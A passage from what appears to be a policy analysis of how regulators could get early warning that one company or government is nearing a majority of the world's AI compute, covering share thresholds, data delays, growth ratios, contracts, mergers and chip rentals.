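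The rule would therefore cover most of the large companies on the day it took effect. Supervisors could still use it to get to know the companies, collect figures from them and build up a record of their growth ratios. But it would not warn them that one of these companies was getting closer to a majority, because the companies would already have passed 5%. Regulators would need a second, higher threshold for that.

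The rule would also have to count rented chips. If only ownership counted, it would cover the cloud companies and miss OpenAI and Anthropic.

Jensen's other idea, a cap on how much compute one company may hold, doesn't depend on advance warning. 杨 reports that he would accept such a cap and compared it to position limits, which restrict how large a stake a single trader can take in some financial markets. Any cap below half would rule out a single-company majority at any growth ratio, provided regulators could enforce it. A cap of 25% would also prevent any two companies from passing half together. Google already owns about 25%, so a cap of 5% would force it to give up about four fifths of its chips, which is hard to imagine.

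A list based on size can miss a small company that is changing fast, and this is a problem for compute as well as for banks. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *what to do if the ai bubble bursts* points out that after the 2008 financial crisis the United States set up a council of agencies to decide which firms were systemically important, and that the government later had to rescue Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on any list. An actor with 4% of the world's compute and a growth ratio of 3 is 2.9 years from a majority, while one with 10% and a ratio of 4/3 is 7.6 years away. A list of actors with at least 5% of the world's compute would include only the second.

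### What delays take away

The warning time starts when an actor crosses the threshold, but regulators can't respond until they know about it. On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI published its estimates of the labs' compute as of the end of December 2025, a delay of just over eight months (0.69 years). If an actor had held 30% on 31 December and its growth ratio was 2, it would have had 41% by the day of publication, and only about six of the 15 months it takes to go from 30% to half would be left. At a ratio of 4/3, it would have had 34%.

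In May, Epoch AI released estimates for the same date that it described as more tentative than its usual data. Using them would have cut the delay to under five months, at some loss of reliability.

Yearly estimates add a further delay. An actor that passed 30% in early January would first appear above it in the estimate for that December, which might be published the following September, about 20 months after the actor crossed the threshold. At a ratio of 2, the actor would have had its majority for five months by then. The threshold would have to be 24% or lower to give any warning in that case. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for owners have shorter gaps, but they don't measure how much compute the labs use.

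A regulator with the power to demand figures could remove most of this delay, because companies know how many chips they run and only the world total needs estimating. At a ratio of 2, a regulator that wants a full year to respond could wait until an actor held 33% if the data were immediate, but would have to act on a reported share of 24% if the data were eight months old.

Institutions then need time to act, and they have usually needed years. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly. The hearing on remedies began in April 2025 (CBS News, *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today*, 2025). In July 2026 the government's lawyers were asking an appeals court to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost,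 *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides have asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), more than six years after the suit began. They are also still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order.

New laws can take nearly as long as lawsuits. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages after that.

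The table shows how low a threshold would have to be for each of these processes to finish before the actor reached half of the world's AI compute. Each row assumes the process starts as soon as the data come out, 0.69 years after the actor crosses the threshold.

| Time the institution needs | Years in all | Ratio 4/3 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.69 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
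| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3.97 | 24% | 17% | 6% |
| Search case, lawsuit to monopoly ruling | 4.48 | 22% | 14% | 4% |
| Search case, lawsuit to December 2026 | 6.82 | 12% | 6% | 1% |

Given these figures, Jensen's 5% threshold no longer looks strangely low. Even at a ratio of 2, it would leave enough time for something like the AI Act, though not quite enough for a case like Google's to reach its first ruling.

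The search case is probably too pessimistic a comparison, because the government had to prove that Google had broken the law, whereas a threshold rule would only require it to show that a company had exceeded a set share. If lawmakers decided in advance what should happen at that share, regulators could perhaps act within a year. But a ruling doesn't always change who owns the assets. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts US antitrust agencies' record in trying to break up major technology companies at 0–3. Stopping an actor at 30% may therefore be much easier than taking compute away from one that already has 55%.

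### Signals that could come earlier

Regulators could also watch an actor's share of newly added compute, its growth ratio and its signed contracts, which can all change before its share of the total stock does.

**Share of additions.** In 2025, OpenAI took about 12% of the AI compute that came into operation and Anthropic about 9%. Neither can reach half of the world's AI compute through new chips until it takes more than half of additions, so their shares of additions are useful for ruling out a majority in the near future.

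An actor's share of annual additions can reach half with little warning before it holds a majority of the stock. If an actor's compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, the actor accounts for half of the compute added in a year that it starts with a third of the stock. It reaches half of the stock 1.4 years after the start of that year, or about five months after the year ends. If the data for the year were published eight months after it ended, the actor would already have had a majority for about three months. The timing is the same if the 3x growth applies to everyone else's compute rather than the world total, but the actor then starts the year with 40% of the stock.

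Quarterly data would help a little, since the first quarter in which the actor takes half of additions ends about eight months before it reaches half of the stock. The warning comes much earlier when compute grows slowly. If everyone else's compute grew 1.2x a year and the actor's grew 1.6x, the year in which the actor took half of additions would begin 3.8 years before it reached a majority.

Additions are most informative when an actor suddenly changes its behaviour. If the world's stock triples every year and an actor with 20% of it doubles its share of additions from 20% to 40%, its share of the stock reaches only 25% after one quarter. A change from 20% to 25% could easily be an estimation error, but a doubling of its share of additions is harder to explain that way. But a lab's additions usually have to be calculated by subtracting one uncertain estimate from another. The ends of the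 90% interval for OpenAI's compute in 2025 put its share of that year's additions at 8% and 16%.

A growth ratio can show that a small actor is on course for a majority long before its share looks alarming. Instead of using a fixed share as the threshold, regulators could set each actor's threshold at 1 / (1 + ratio^N), where ratio is the actor's own growth ratio and N is the number of years of warning, and act when its share passed that figure. The table applies a five-year version of the rule to 2025, using two estimates for each lab.

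| Lab and method | Share at end of 2025 | Growth ratio in 2025 | Five-year threshold | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from its power capacity | 11% | 1.47 | 13% | No |
| OpenAI, from its spending | 10% | 1.01 | 48% | No |
| Anthropic, from its power capacity | 7% | 1.84 | 5% | Yes |
| Anthropic, if its compute matched its spending | 5% | 1.10 | 39% | No |

The rule would flag Anthropic and not the larger OpenAI, which seems right if Anthropic really grew that fast. But the other estimate for Anthropic moves its threshold from 5% to 39%. With data this uncertain, the rule would raise false alarms and miss real cases. Large growth ratios also tend to shrink over time. Several years of figures from the companies would make the rule much more usable. Until then, it might be sensible to let a high growth ratio trigger only a demand for better data.

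Signed contracts can give years of notice, because labs sign for capacity well before it exists. Some of the capacity Anthropic has committed to pay for starts only between 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI notes that the multi-gigawatt expansions Anthropic signed with Amazon and Google in April will arrive over several years. But chip deliveries give very little notice. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

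Contracts give only a minimum for a lab's future compute, because the lab can sign for more later. To turn them into a share, regulators also need a forecast of the world total. Contracts for 60 GW by the end of 2028 would be 36% of a world total of 165 GW, but 48% of a total of 125 GW. Many contracts also aren't public. Anthropic's are partly visible only because of its share sale, and a private company could sign for just as much without disclosing it.

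Construction sites are harder to hide than contracts, and large ones take years to fill. But a half-built data centre reveals how much power will be available without revealing who will use it. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models and then rented it to Anthropic. If regulators could see only one of the two, contracts would probably be best, since they name the user and the start date.

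### Sudden transfers

These signals work only when an actor gains share by adding compute faster than others do. Compute can also change hands in a single step, and then past growth gives no warning.

Mergers are the clearest case in which a share threshold could give no warning. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two largest users, had about 21% between them, so merging would not have given them a majority. On Dylan Patel's forecast, however, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 27% by the end of 2028. Neither would have crossed a 30% threshold, but a merger would give them 53% combined.

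Such mergers may be most likely when growth is weak. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the railroad industry's could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In a bust, labs would cancel orders and their growth ratios would fall, so trend data would look reassuring just as the risk of a merger rose. Merger review would still give some notice, since US law requires companies to report large mergers before completing them.

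A government could also take control of compute directly. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government take 50% stakes in all companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue and put them in a fund run by seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate (Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026)). If the plan covered the five large cloud companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the fund's proportional share would be about 36%. If a 50% stake gave the fund control of each company, it would control the full 71% from the first day.

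Owning shares does not by itself give control over what the chips do, and Congress would debate a plan like this in public for months. In an emergency, though, the government might seize the chips without notice. Most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States, so to get a majority the government would need only the legal power and the will to take it over.

Anthropic has already rented Colossus 1, which gave it about 300,000 H100e, close to 2% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second data centre, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone would raise Anthropic's end-of-2025 share from 7.4% to 9.3%. Without the rental, the company would have needed about ten months to gain that much at a growth ratio of 4/3.

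The chips were already running, so chip orders and construction sites could not have given warning of the deal. A transfer of this size matters less to an actor closer to half. An actor with 40% would gain two percentage points in about three and a half months if its compute grew by a factor of 4/3 a year relative to everyone else's. But if that actor rented a tenth of the world's compute, it would reach half at once.

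Regulators could allow for this by lowering the threshold by the size of the largest plausible deal. A 30% threshold, which gives three years of notice at a ratio of 4/3, would drop to 28% to cover another deal the size of Colossus 1, or to 20% to cover one five times as large. Regulators could also require companies to report large rentals before the chips change hands, as companies already must with large mergers.
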